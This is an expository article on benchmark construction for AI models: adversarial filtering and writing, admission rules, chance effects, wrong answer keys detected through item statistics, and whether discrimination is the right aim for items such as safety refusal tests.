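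The filter removed items that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On a sample of the rejected items, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% without seeing the question. Models whose choices resembled Haiku's tended to have larger score drops from the filtering. The correlation is 0.89, but it falls to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, and a correlation of that size could be chance with only 11 models.

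Filtering with a weak model also did not make the questions harder for the strongest model. With the full question visible, GPT-5.6 correctly answered 96% of both the kept and the rejected questions in the sample. Haiku itself scored 57.5% on the kept questions and 80.5% on the rejected ones.

Changing the format of the options may work better than filtering. In the law exam suite LEXam, options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the question, so they mean nothing on their own. When Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, models did no better than chance.

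### Recovering scores on the original pool

A builder can sometimes estimate a model's score on the original pool from its results on a filtered suite. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) do this by calculating the model's accuracy at each level of difficulty, then averaging these accuracies, weighting each by its level's share of the original pool.

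Suppose 700 of 1,000 items are easy and 300 are hard, and a model solves 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. If a builder keeps all the hard items but only 100 random easy ones, the model's score falls to 57.5%. Weighting the easy and hard accuracies by their shares of the original pool, 0.7 and 0.3, gives 80% again.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried this with small image classifiers. They built harder datasets by combining a random sample of images with an equal number of the hardest remaining ones, measuring difficulty by the average error of many earlier models. One network scored 69.1% on the harder version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The correction gave an estimate of 76.4% for the original version, and the network's actual score was 76.7%.

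The method works only if the items kept at each level are typical of that level. When the researchers chose hard images so that every class appeared equally often, one estimate was 78.8%, while the actual score was 75.0%. Adversarial filtering violates this condition much more severely. If A is the filter model, it fails every remaining item at every level, so the correction would estimate its score on the whole pool as 0%. The correction also can't be applied to a level with no remaining items.

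A builder can avoid handicapping either model by also keeping a random sample of the items that the filter model solves, and weighting each group by its share of the original pool. In the example with A and B, the suite could keep A's 200 failures and 50 of the 800 items A solves, for a total of 250 items instead of 1,000. A solves all of the 50 and none of the 200, so it scores 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0%, or 80%. B can be expected to solve 90% of the 50 and solves 40% of the 200, so its expected score is also 80%, with a standard error of about three points.

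## Writing new questions that current models fail

Adversarial filtering selects from existing items, so it works only while the pool still contains some that models fail. Once models solve nearly everything in these pools, builders turn to adversarial writing. People write new items, one or more models answer them, and the builder keeps the ones the models fail. A writer who sees a model's answer can also change the question and try again.

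### The writing loop

The method became widely known through Adversarial NLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues published in 2020. Like SNLI, it tests models on whether one text implies or contradicts another. A writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to match. A model then predicted the label, and the writer tried again if the prediction was right. Once the model got a sentence wrong, other people checked the label before the item went into the dataset. The researchers ran three rounds, with a stronger model in each new round. Dynabench, a website that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues described in 2021, extended the method to other tasks, such as answering questions and detecting hate speech.

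*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used the loop on a larger scale. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for a prize pool of $500,000, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which went to expert reviewers, and 2,500 made it into the exam. Google DeepMind opened a similar search to the public in November 2026. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the search offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

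Such rewards encourage writers to submit any question the models fail, so builders also restrict what may make a question hard. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions from 49 mathematicians. They told the writers that a question must not be difficult only because of the computation, because a model might mistake a variable called π for the number, or because the solution relies on work that isn't publicly accessible.

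### Three admission rules

Builders also have to decide how badly models must do on a question for it to qualify. The table compares the rules of three recent suites. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a set of simple questions from Google, designed to test whether models get easy things right every time.

| Suite | Who tries the question | The question passes if |
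|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | several leading models | all fail, or on multiple choice do worse on average than guessing |
| Leipzig benchmark | five models, one try each | at most three of the five are right |
| Humanity's First Exam | five models, four tries each | at least one of the 20 answers is wrong |

Under the first rule, the strongest model on the panel has the most influence, because a question it solves usually fails to qualify. The Leipzig rule lets in any question that the two weakest models fail, even if the other three solve it easily. Under the third rule, a single weak model can be enough to qualify a question, even if the other four never fail. A model that solves a question 60% of the time has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in four tries.

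The Leipzig writers made their questions much harder for the models than their rule required. The rule allowed up to three correct answers per question, but the five models averaged fewer than one, with 88 correct answers across the 100 questions. Stump and colleagues report that many contributors kept revising questions that had already passed.

### Failing by chance

Models often give different answers to the same question on different tries, so a question can pass just because the models happened to get it wrong. The next table shows how likely this is with five equally able models whose answers are independent.

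| Chance that a model solves the question on one try | All five fail once | At most three of five are right | At least one error in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 95% | under 0.1% | 2% | 64% |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 26% | 99% |
| 50% | 3% | 81% | 100% |
| 20% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| 5% | 77% | 100% | 100% |

Under the third rule, a question that every model solves 95% of the time has a 64% chance of entering the suite, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ is 0.64. The strictest rule almost always rejects such a question, but it still admits a third of the questions that each model solves 20% of the time.

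Real answers are not independent. If each model always repeated its first answer, 20 tries would give no more evidence than five, and the 64% would fall to 23%. If all models tended to fail the same questions, all-model failures would be more common than in the table.

Resubmitting a question makes it more likely to pass the filter by luck. Suppose each of five models solves a question half the time, and all five must fail for it to pass. One submission has a 3% chance of passing, but if the writer submits 20 slightly reworded versions, the chance that at least one passes is 47%. Phan and colleagues encouraged writers to adjust a question, for instance by changing the number of answer options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is a sensible way to remove lucky successes, but questions that the models failed by bad luck stay in unless the models also get another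 try at them.

The Leipzig benchmark shows how much answers vary. After the workshop, Surge AI ran three of the five panel models 20 more times on each question.

| Model | Right at admission | Right on later tries | Questions solved at least once | Questions solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 52% | 75 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 20% | 40 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 15% | 44 | 1 |

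GPT-5.5 solved 48 of the 100 questions on some tries but not others. All three models did better on later tries than on the tries used to select the questions. Choosing questions because the models had failed them would produce this difference, although the settings may also have differed.

GPT-5.5 gave no answer in 611 of the 2,000 later tries, almost two thirds of its 957 failures. At admission, the organisers reran a model up to three times if it timed out or produced an error, then counted it as wrong, so a question could be admitted because it took too long. The models also had no web search or code execution at that point, so a failure at admission shows only that a model failed under those conditions. Stump and colleagues later tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 68 questions with web search but no code execution, and 90 with code execution and a higher effort setting.

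### Questions that the whole panel fails

If no model in the panel solves a question, the builder can't measure how well it discriminates between models. A builder who keeps the question is predicting that later models will differ on it, but it may stay unsolved for years, or its answer key may be wrong.

That prediction can be checked against the Leipzig results. All five panel models failed 41 of the questions on their first try, so a rule requiring every model to fail would have kept only those 41. Three of the same models then solved 25 of them in the extra 20 tries, so most of these questions weren't beyond the panel. In June 2026, stronger versions of two of the models solved another 14. By the end of September, only one question remained unsolved.

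That month, Stump and colleagues gave nine newer configurations (models with particular settings) one try at every question. All nine solved the same 31 questions and none solved four, so the other 65 separate at least some of the configurations. But Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 55 of those 65. It scored 41, while the others scored between 75 and 91, and it gave no answer to another 41 questions.

The benchmark is less useful for comparing the top models. GPT-6 Astra solved 91 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85. GPT-6 Astra solved ten that Claude missed, and Claude solved four that GPT-6 Astra missed. If each of those 14 questions were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would happen 18% of the time. No question was solved by only one configuration.

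The best single-try score on the benchmark rose from 44 to 91 in four and a half months. Improved mathematical ability explains only part of the rise, since the newer models could search the web and most could run code. The questions, but not the answers, had also been public since June, before any of these models came out. Stump and colleagues therefore treat the series of dated results as their finding, not any single score. They also conclude that exercises based on published research have reached their limits as a test of the best models.

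### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

The first models that Phan and colleagues tested on the finished exam scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 13.4% (o3-mini, on the questions without images). Questions were included only if the models had failed them, and the researchers attribute the nonzero scores to random variation in the models' answers. They chose not to filter the questions again, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

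The exam changed slightly after its release. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind it, reports on its leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, that the organisers finalised the 2,500 questions in April 2025 after removing confirmed errors and questions whose answers were easy to find online. To find the searchable questions, they looked for ones that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, then checked each by hand. The manual check matters because a model may get a question right on the second try by luck.

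Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Grok 4 Heavy at 44.4% in July 2025 and the first score above 50%, Kimi K2.6's 54.0%, in April 2026. By that list, the forecast was a few months early. Notes on an Anthropic model, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, give Claude Mythos Preview 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain of about eight points from tools alone. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in Artificial Analysis' own test in June 2026, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions.

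These scores come from different test conditions, so they are more useful for showing the trend than for ranking the models. In under 18 months, the best models went from solving about one question in ten to solving well over half. The organisers' strategy of choosing questions that nearly every model failed therefore worked, at least for a time. Some of the remaining failures are due to errors in the answer key.

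Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations and uses HLE-Diamond in its index instead. Scores on that refined set, such as Claude Opus 5.5's 68%, can't be compared directly with scores on the original exam because the questions are different.

### Why the models looked so overconfident

Phan and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was in its answers. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions it answers with 80% confidence. On this exam, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was between 73 and 89 percentage points, which they take as a sign that models make up answers.

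Choosing questions because a model failed them can produce much of that gap between confidence and accuracy, even if the model is well calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of its answers on 100 questions and gets 80 right. If the builder keeps only the 20 it got wrong and the model repeats its answers, its confidence will still be 80% but its score will be zero. Its calibration error is now 80 percentage points, although the model hasn't changed.

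Models that weren't used for admission should show a smaller effect, whose size depends on how often they make the same mistakes as the panel. The result is good evidence that models don't recognise which of these questions they will get wrong, but much weaker evidence of how overconfident they are on ordinary questions.

### Building Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that people find easy. They began with social media posts showing simple mistakes by leading models, then sorted a pilot set of 500 prompts into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or putting a list in order. For each skill they wrote new questions, called seeds. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and it had to seem absurd for a leading model to fail it. At least one of the five panel models also had to get it wrong in four tries.

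They then wrote four variants of each seed by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. They added two models to the panel for the variants, and a variant qualified only if at least one of the seven models failed it. A seed and its variants form a family.

| Step | Families | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that passed the first checks | 321 seeds | 321 |
| Seeds with four variants that also caused a failure | 315 | 1,575 |
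| At least three of four people solved the seed | 251 | 1,255 |
| Audit for ambiguity, wrong answers and faulty variants | 136 | 680 |
| One variant dropped from each family | 136 | 544 |

Only six seeds dropped out because the researchers couldn't find four variants that caused a failure, far fewer than the human test and the audit removed. This suggests the requirement was easy to meet. With seven models and four tries each, a variant that every model solves 95% of the time has a 76% chance of causing at least one failure, and the researchers could write another if it didn't.

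The human test is also subject to luck. If 60% of people can solve a seed, there is a 48% chance that at least three of four raters will solve it. The human raters answered correctly 80.3% of the time on all 315 seeds and 90.8% of the time on the 136 that remained. The second figure is probably too high, because the same answers were used to decide which seeds to keep. Selecting seeds that people solve and the panel models fail makes the difference between them look larger than it is.

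### Being right every time

None of the 18 models in the main results belonged to the panel, and 16 of them were released after data collection ended. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, compared with 90.8% for people, who worked without tools and answered only the seeds. By this measure, the suite was close to saturation when it was published in November 2026.

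Kelly and colleagues therefore score families more strictly. Each model tries each prompt six times. If it is right *c* times, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is

(*c*/6) × ((*c* − 1)/5) × ((*c* − 2)/4) × ((*c* − 3)/3)

A prompt scores 1 if all six of the model's answers are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are and 0 if three or fewer are. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores. A model that makes one mistake in a family's 24 tries is right 96% of the time but scores only 1/3 for that family.

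On this measure, the five best models average 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost score comes from prompts that a model fails on all six tries, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes solves.

Strict scoring also separates models better. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on families. The margin of error on that lead also grows, but less, from about 3 points to about 9. Strict scoring still doesn't separate the two best models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which are 5.5 points apart with a margin of error of nearly 7.

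The loose admission rule makes more sense with this scoring, because a reliability test should detect a 5% failure rate. A prompt that a model solves 95% of the time is nearly useless in a test with one try, but with four such prompts and four tries at each, the model would get all 16 answers right only 44% of the time.

How people would do on the same measure is less clear, because each person tried a seed only once and nobody tried the variants. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The suite therefore shows that models are not perfectly reliable, but it does not show that people are more reliable.

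### What adversarial selection does to the results

Kelly and colleagues caution that they selected the tasks to expose models' blind spots, so the tasks aren't a representative sample of everyday questions. The mix of skills is also uneven, with 17 families for spatial reasoning, two for logical deduction, and none for three of the original 23 skills. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers, but that share would change with a different mix.

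The 16 models that came out after data collection had no influence on which questions were originally admitted, but their answers helped the researchers find faulty questions in the audit and choose which variant to drop from each family. If the audit hadn't flagged any of a family's variants, the researchers dropped one that models solved most often.

Models related to those on the panel may also have a small disadvantage, as with filtered suites. Of the seven panel models, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. OpenAI's models now hold five of the top eight places, but they may be better at these tasks, and the effects Li measured for related models on other suites were mostly small. A panel with equal numbers of models from each company would have made the comparison easier to interpret.

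In 83 of the 122 families where at least two models failed, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed tries, which is good evidence that many of the failures aren't due to chance. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 failures on the other three prompts combined. A prompt like this may test a real weakness that many models share, or it may contain a flaw that the audit missed.

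### Choosing the public fifth

Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the 544 prompts and kept the rest secret. To choose the public prompts, they fitted a two-parameter item response theory model to results from 26 combinations of AI model and effort setting. Within each skill, they grouped the seeds by difficulty and took the top 20% of each group by discrimination. They published the resulting 28 seeds with all their variants.

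Scores on the public part have a rank correlation of 0.97 with scores on the full suite. As with other short suites, this figure is inflated because the full suite includes the public part. Even if scores on different prompts were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the total score on a fifth of the prompts would have a correlation of 0.45 with the total score on all of them.

However, the overlap makes little difference when the correlation is as high as 0.97. If scores on the public and secret parts vary by the same amount across models, an ordinary correlation of 0.97 with the whole implies a correlation of about 0.95 with the secret part alone.

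A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't compare its selection with a random one. The 18 models' single-try scores have a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Judging by the published margins of error, a model's score on 28 random families would typically differ from its full score by about 2.4 points, which would give a correlation with the full suite of about 0.96. This is a rough estimate, and rank correlations can differ, but it suggests that choosing the seeds by difficulty and discrimination may have added very little.

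The correlation shows that the public prompts can distinguish strong models from weak ones about as well as the whole suite does, as long as nobody trains on them. A few weak models are enough to produce a high correlation, so it doesn't show that the prompts can rank the leading models. Because the published seeds are the ones with the highest discrimination, the suite loses some of its most informative questions if developers train on them. To find out whether the selection worked, the researchers could compare public and secret scores for models that weren't among the 26 combinations, and repeat the comparison with random sets of 28 families.

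## Why selection by failure collects faulty questions

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its answer key is wrong. A builder who keeps the questions that models fail collects both kinds. Better models fail fewer of the sound questions but about as many of the faulty ones, so faulty questions make up a larger share of the collection as models improve.

### From a twentieth of the pool to a third of the suite

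Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items have a wrong answer key. Models fail 95% of those, because a correct answer doesn't match the key and an incorrect one rarely does. They also fail 10% of the 950 sound items. If the builder keeps only the items that models fail, the suite will contain about 48 faulty items and 95 sound ones, so about a third of it will be faulty.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If a share *e* of the pool is faulty, and models fail a share *F* of the faulty items and *S* of the sound ones, the faulty share of the suite is

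*eF* / (*eF* + (1 − *e*)*S*)

Once models fail only 2% of the sound items, the filter keeps 19 of those and the same 47.5 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises to 71%. If a model could solve every sound item, the filter would keep only faulty ones.

The result depends heavily on *S*. If the candidate questions are so hard that models fail 60% of the sound ones, only 8% of the suite is faulty. Starting with hard questions therefore works better than searching a large, easy pool for a few failures, although writers probably make more mistakes when writing hard questions.

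The share of faulty questions also depends on the admission rule. With two models whose failures are independent, 83% of the suite is faulty if both must fail a question for it to be admitted, but only 22% if one failure is enough. Real models often fail the same questions, which brings the two figures closer together.

The formula counts only wrong keys and treats them all alike. Models may match the key of an ambiguous question half the time, so filtering concentrates ambiguous questions less than wrongly keyed ones. The formula also ignores how writers respond to the filter. Someone writing a sound question has to find something the models can't do, but a writer who gets the answer wrong can get a question through almost at once.

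Other suites show signs of the same effect. Annotators agreed with the answer keys less often after AFLite filtering, and the audit of Humanity's First Exam removed 115 of 251 question families.

### Expert review before or after the filter

The next table assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the faulty items and reject no sound ones.

| | Items to review | Faulty share if models fail 10% of sound items | Faulty share if they fail 2% |
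|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 33% | 71% |
| Review before filtering | 1,000 | 9% | 33% |
| Review after filtering | 143 or 67 | 9% | 33% |

Reviewing items after filtering rather than before doesn't change the share that are faulty, as long as the reviewers are equally accurate. It is much cheaper, though, because there are 143 items to check instead of 1,000, so the same budget pays for seven times as long on each. But the items left after filtering are probably the hardest to check.

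A builder who reviews items before filtering them can also misjudge the result. The review lowers the faulty share of the pool to 1%, but the filter then raises it to 9%. To keep the final share at the original 5%, reviewers have to catch 89% of the faulty items if models fail 10% of the sound ones, and 98% if models fail 2%.

Humanity's Last Exam had people review questions after models had failed them. If 5% of the 70,000 submission attempts had a wrong answer key and models failed 95% of those, about a quarter of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers were faulty. Reviewers were not expected to check a worked solution if that would take more than five minutes. The project added a student audit and a bug bounty that paid people to report errors.

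### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a lab that builds AI agents for science, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. The Decoder reported the findings in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and Ríos (2025) describes them in more detail in a short article, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan and colleagues responded with their own figures in a later version of their paper. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) checked physics questions before using them in an experiment. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam for Alibaba.

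| Audit | Questions checked | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | published research contradicts the key | about 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | two samples of 200 | experts disagree with the key | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | a biology, chemistry and health subset | experts disagree with the key | about 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
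| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | the key is incorrect or unphysical | 16 questions |
| Zhai and colleagues | all 2,500 | question and key are both free of problems | 668 passed unchanged |

FutureHouse used independent experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches published papers. According to Ríos, the literature supported about half of the keys, and another fifth depended on interpretation. The estimates of 18%, 25% and 29% concern similar questions, so much of the difference probably comes from how much disagreement each audit required. A published paper can also be wrong, and an expert may disagree with a correct key. Ríos attributes the high error rate to the rule that admitted only questions the models failed.

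Phan and colleagues regard some expert disagreement as normal for questions this hard. They responded with HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they can keep revising. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted biology and chemistry questions.

The physics sample was not random. Yeadon and colleagues started with 228 questions and left out any that had images, had multiple-choice answers, or required only recall. Of the 99 that remained, 16 had a wrong or unphysical key. The team also dropped 11 questions during labelling because they were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. One asked about metal fatigue without giving the maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard.

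The main experiment used 79 of the 99 questions, 14 of them with corrected answer keys. If those 14 are among the 16 with wrong keys, at most two of the dropped questions had a wrong key and at least nine had some other fault. In that case, about a quarter of the 99 questions were unsuitable as written.

### What changed in HLE-Verified

The 73% of questions that didn't pass Alibaba's audit were not necessarily wrong. Zhai and colleagues first had outside experts judge each question, answer key and worked solution. They also compared the key with eight attempts from each of several leading models. Their own experts then passed a question only if they saw no serious risk of ambiguity. Two teams independently proposed repairs for the rest, and a final review accepted 1,143 repaired questions. Some of these repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The other 689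 questions remained uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide.

The models' results give a better estimate of how many scored questions changed. On the text-only exam, the revisions raised GPT-5.2's score from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions whose wording or answer key changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. If all of the overall gain comes from those questions, they make up about 26% of the exam (9.9/38.1). The same calculation for the six other models in the published results gives 24% to 29%.

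On the changed questions, the seven models matched the original keys 8% to 20% of the time, so their failure rate was 80% to 92%, somewhat below the 95% in the Bayes example. If a quarter of the exam's questions are like these, a model that answered every question correctly would still score less than 80% on the original version.

The revisions raised all seven models' scores but didn't change their order, except to separate a tie. They also reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions from 63 to 28 points. So some of the overconfidence that Phan and colleagues reported was probably justified confidence in answers marked wrong under the original answer key.

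These gains call for caution because the reviewers saw models' answers and used models to suggest some repairs, which may have moved the new keys towards the answers models tend to give. Some corrections are also debatable. One example is a question about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the target accepts when both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips introduce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

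### How a wrong key shows up in the response matrix

Checking 2,500 questions by hand is expensive, but item statistics can suggest which ones to check first. For example, a four-option question might have a wrong answer key. A strong model that solves the question 90% of the time and otherwise guesses among the four options would match the wrong key 2.5% of the time. A weak model that solves it only 20% of the time would match the wrong key 20% of the time. The weak model is eight times as likely to get the point, so the question has negative discrimination.

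Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, also look at correlations between pairs of items. They use the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that an answer is right when an underlying normal variable exceeds a threshold, and estimates how closely two such variables are related. In the Rasch model, ability helps on every item, so success on one item should never make success on another less likely. An item that correlates negatively with most others violates this assumption.

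They ranked the items of nine benchmarks this way and had people review the 50 most suspicious in each. A question counted as faulty if it was ambiguous, had a wrong answer key or led the automatic grader to reject correct answers. In the best case, reviewers confirmed 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) as faulty. The reviewers included two medical professionals, a native Thai speaker, a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment, and one of the developers of the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. For two of the nine benchmarks, the review consisted of checking public sources such as Wikipedia.

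Many of the faults were in the grading. For one problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". An AIR-Bench prompt in Australian slang asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that wrote about an actual bird avoided the stereotype and got a better safety score than models that understood the request.

The 84% is hard to interpret without knowing how many unflagged questions are faulty by the same standard. Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 faulty, 28 of them because of grading. If those 100 are typical, a reviewer who picked 50 questions at random would find about 15 faulty ones.

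Correcting a saturated suite can change the ranking of models much more than correcting Humanity's Last Exam did. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K were invalid, and Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of the suite that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-last place to second. Leading models fail so few of the sound questions in a saturated suite that the faulty ones can determine how those models rank.

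### Testing for a falling curve

Items with wrong keys also fit item response curves badly. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the four-parameter model, whose upper limit *d* is the chance that a very able model matches the key. They fit each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. They flag the item if the second curve fits better, because that means stronger models are less likely to match the key.

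The test was applied to 114 models and seven benchmarks, most of which require choosing the best of several responses. It flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels, not counting items where the better response was a matter of taste. If those items are counted as faulty, 81% of all 874 flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

These figures come from GPT-5.4 rather than expert review. It judged which labels were wrong after reading other models' arguments for and against each one. Land and Bikel checked the strongest flags by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a label when neither response was clearly better. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed how the labels ranked by suspicion, but it may still share mistakes with the other strong models. Comparing the human-confirmed 84% with the model-judged 95% therefore can't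 show which method is better.

Much simpler methods work nearly as well. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models gave an answer different from the label had a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. Using the correlation between each item and the rest of its benchmark gave 88%.

Panel size matters more. Land and Bikel's test had a precision of 98% on the 100 most suspicious items with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

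Some of the errors that the test finds were copied from earlier suites. One question in JudgeBench, a suite for models that grade other models, asks how far prey dropped by a hawk travels along its curved path. The correct answer, given in the original textbook problem, is 209.1 metres. The answer key for MMLU-Pro's ten-option version lists 198.7 instead, although 209.1 is among the options, and the mistake was carried over into JudgeBench.

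### Sound items that look broken

Stronger models can score lower than weaker ones on a hard item with a correct key, just as they can on an item with a wrong key. Weak models that guess among four options are right 25% of the time. Stronger models may know enough to fall for a plausible wrong option and do worse than that. Land and Bikel found this pattern in six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, where two independent experts had to solve each question. They counted all six as false alarms because they assumed, without checking, that GPQA's keys were right.

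Sound items can also correlate negatively when a suite measures several abilities. Truong and colleagues show that this can happen if a trait that helps on one item hurts on another, as when strict refusal helps on HarmBench but hurts on OR-Bench-Hard. An evaluator who combined those two suites would get negative correlations between many of their items even if every answer key were correct.

Discrimination can't be computed for an item that every model fails, and the scores are all zeros whether the item is very hard or has a wrong answer key. A rule that admits only questions the whole panel fails therefore selects items for which these statistics can't separate hard questions from faulty ones. If a weak model later gets one right by luck, the item's correlation with total score turns negative, but a single guess is little evidence of a fault.

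Land and Bikel removed 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the label, because their test couldn't use them. After reading these items, they judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be a matter of taste. Four were versions of the same fraction problem, in which the supposedly better response had copied the fraction incorrectly. However, models later solved at least 40 of the 41 Leipzig mathematics questions that the whole panel had failed at first. Choosing the better of two responses is easy enough that unanimous failure points to a bad label, but in research mathematics it can simply mean that the questions are hard.

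The models' actual answers can help show why they failed a question. If ten unrelated models give the same number and the answer key has a different one, an expert should check the key first. Ten different answers suggest that the question is hard or unclear. A response matrix can't show this difference, because it records ten zeros in both cases. Agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, since the models may share a misconception.

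Stronger models can also settle later whether the key is right, and Land and Bikel recommend repeating the test as new models are released. A new model's agreement with the key is good evidence for the key only if the model hasn't already seen it. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score responses, agreed with 78% of the preference labels that Land and Bikel had flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data included some of the labels or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but the developers haven't released the data needed to check.

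## Whether separating strong from weak is the right aim

Most of the selection methods so far reward items that separate strong models from weak ones. The argument for this has three steps. Builders make suites to compare systems. Items that don't separate those systems add cost and noise. Builders should therefore remove them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) goes furthest, defining a benchmark's validity as the extent to which its items discriminate among leading models. In its formula, an item's discriminating power is

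φ(*b* − *c*)(1 − *z*)

where *b* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the leading models, and *z* is how predictable the item has become, for example because it appears in training data. The function φ is small when the item is much too easy or much too hard. By this definition, an arithmetic test was valid while leading models still made mistakes in arithmetic and is invalid now, although it measures the same skill.

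### What easy items cost

Easy items cost money to run, but they don't necessarily add noise. In the earlier benchmark of 1,000 items, models A and B score 72% and 68% and disagree only within a set of 200. Dropping the other 800 items widens the gap from 4 points to 20, but it also raises the standard error of the gap from about 1 point to about 5, so the ranking is no more certain than before.

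An item that every model always solves can't add noise, because its result never varies. Noise comes from items that models solve or fail by luck, and removing those reduces it. Removing the easy items saves money, which the builder can spend on more items that the models disagree about.

### Tests that everyone should pass

The argument's first step, that suites exist to compare systems, leaves out the other purposes a suite can have. Educational testers had this dispute in the 1960s. Popham (2014), in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, traces it to the psychologist Robert Glaser, who tested bomber crews during the Second World War. Glaser compared each trainee with earlier trainees, which worked well for filling a limited number of places. He later worked on teaching materials that their authors revised until nearly every student learned the content, so scores bunched near the top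 and comparing students became pointless.

In 1963 Glaser proposed judging a score against a defined body of knowledge, an approach he called criterion-referenced measurement. Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A criterion-referenced reading of a score is that the student can spell 90% of the list, while a norm-referenced reading is that the student did better than 78% of other students. If the whole class can spell 90% of the words, the teacher still learns something useful from the criterion-referenced reading.

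Popham and Husek argued in 1969 that a mastery test should not drop an item just because every student passes it. Such an item has zero variance and zero discrimination, but everyone may pass because the teaching worked. That is a good result, and deleting the item would remove evidence that the students had learned.

Woodson replied in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests* that this argument is based on item statistics from one sample. An item may have no variance in a class that has mastered the subject, but it should have some when people who haven't mastered the subject also take the test. If they all answer it correctly too, the item doesn't test mastery.

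Both points apply to safety tests. Suppose a suite contains 300 requests for help with serious crimes, and every acceptable model should refuse all of them. If every model on the market does refuse them, a builder who selects items by discrimination would discard the whole suite, even though a regulator would hope to see those perfect scores. Woodson's point suggests that running the suite on a model without safety training would be a better check. Any items this model also passes don't test safety training. So discrimination still matters, but the items need to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones, and every model on sale may be acceptable.

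In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI describes a standard set of disallowed requests on which its recent models are close to perfect. The company says the set is no longer useful for measuring incremental changes, and plans to stop publishing the results in favour of a harder set. That makes sense for tracking progress, but outsiders could then no longer check whether a later model had become worse on the basic requests.

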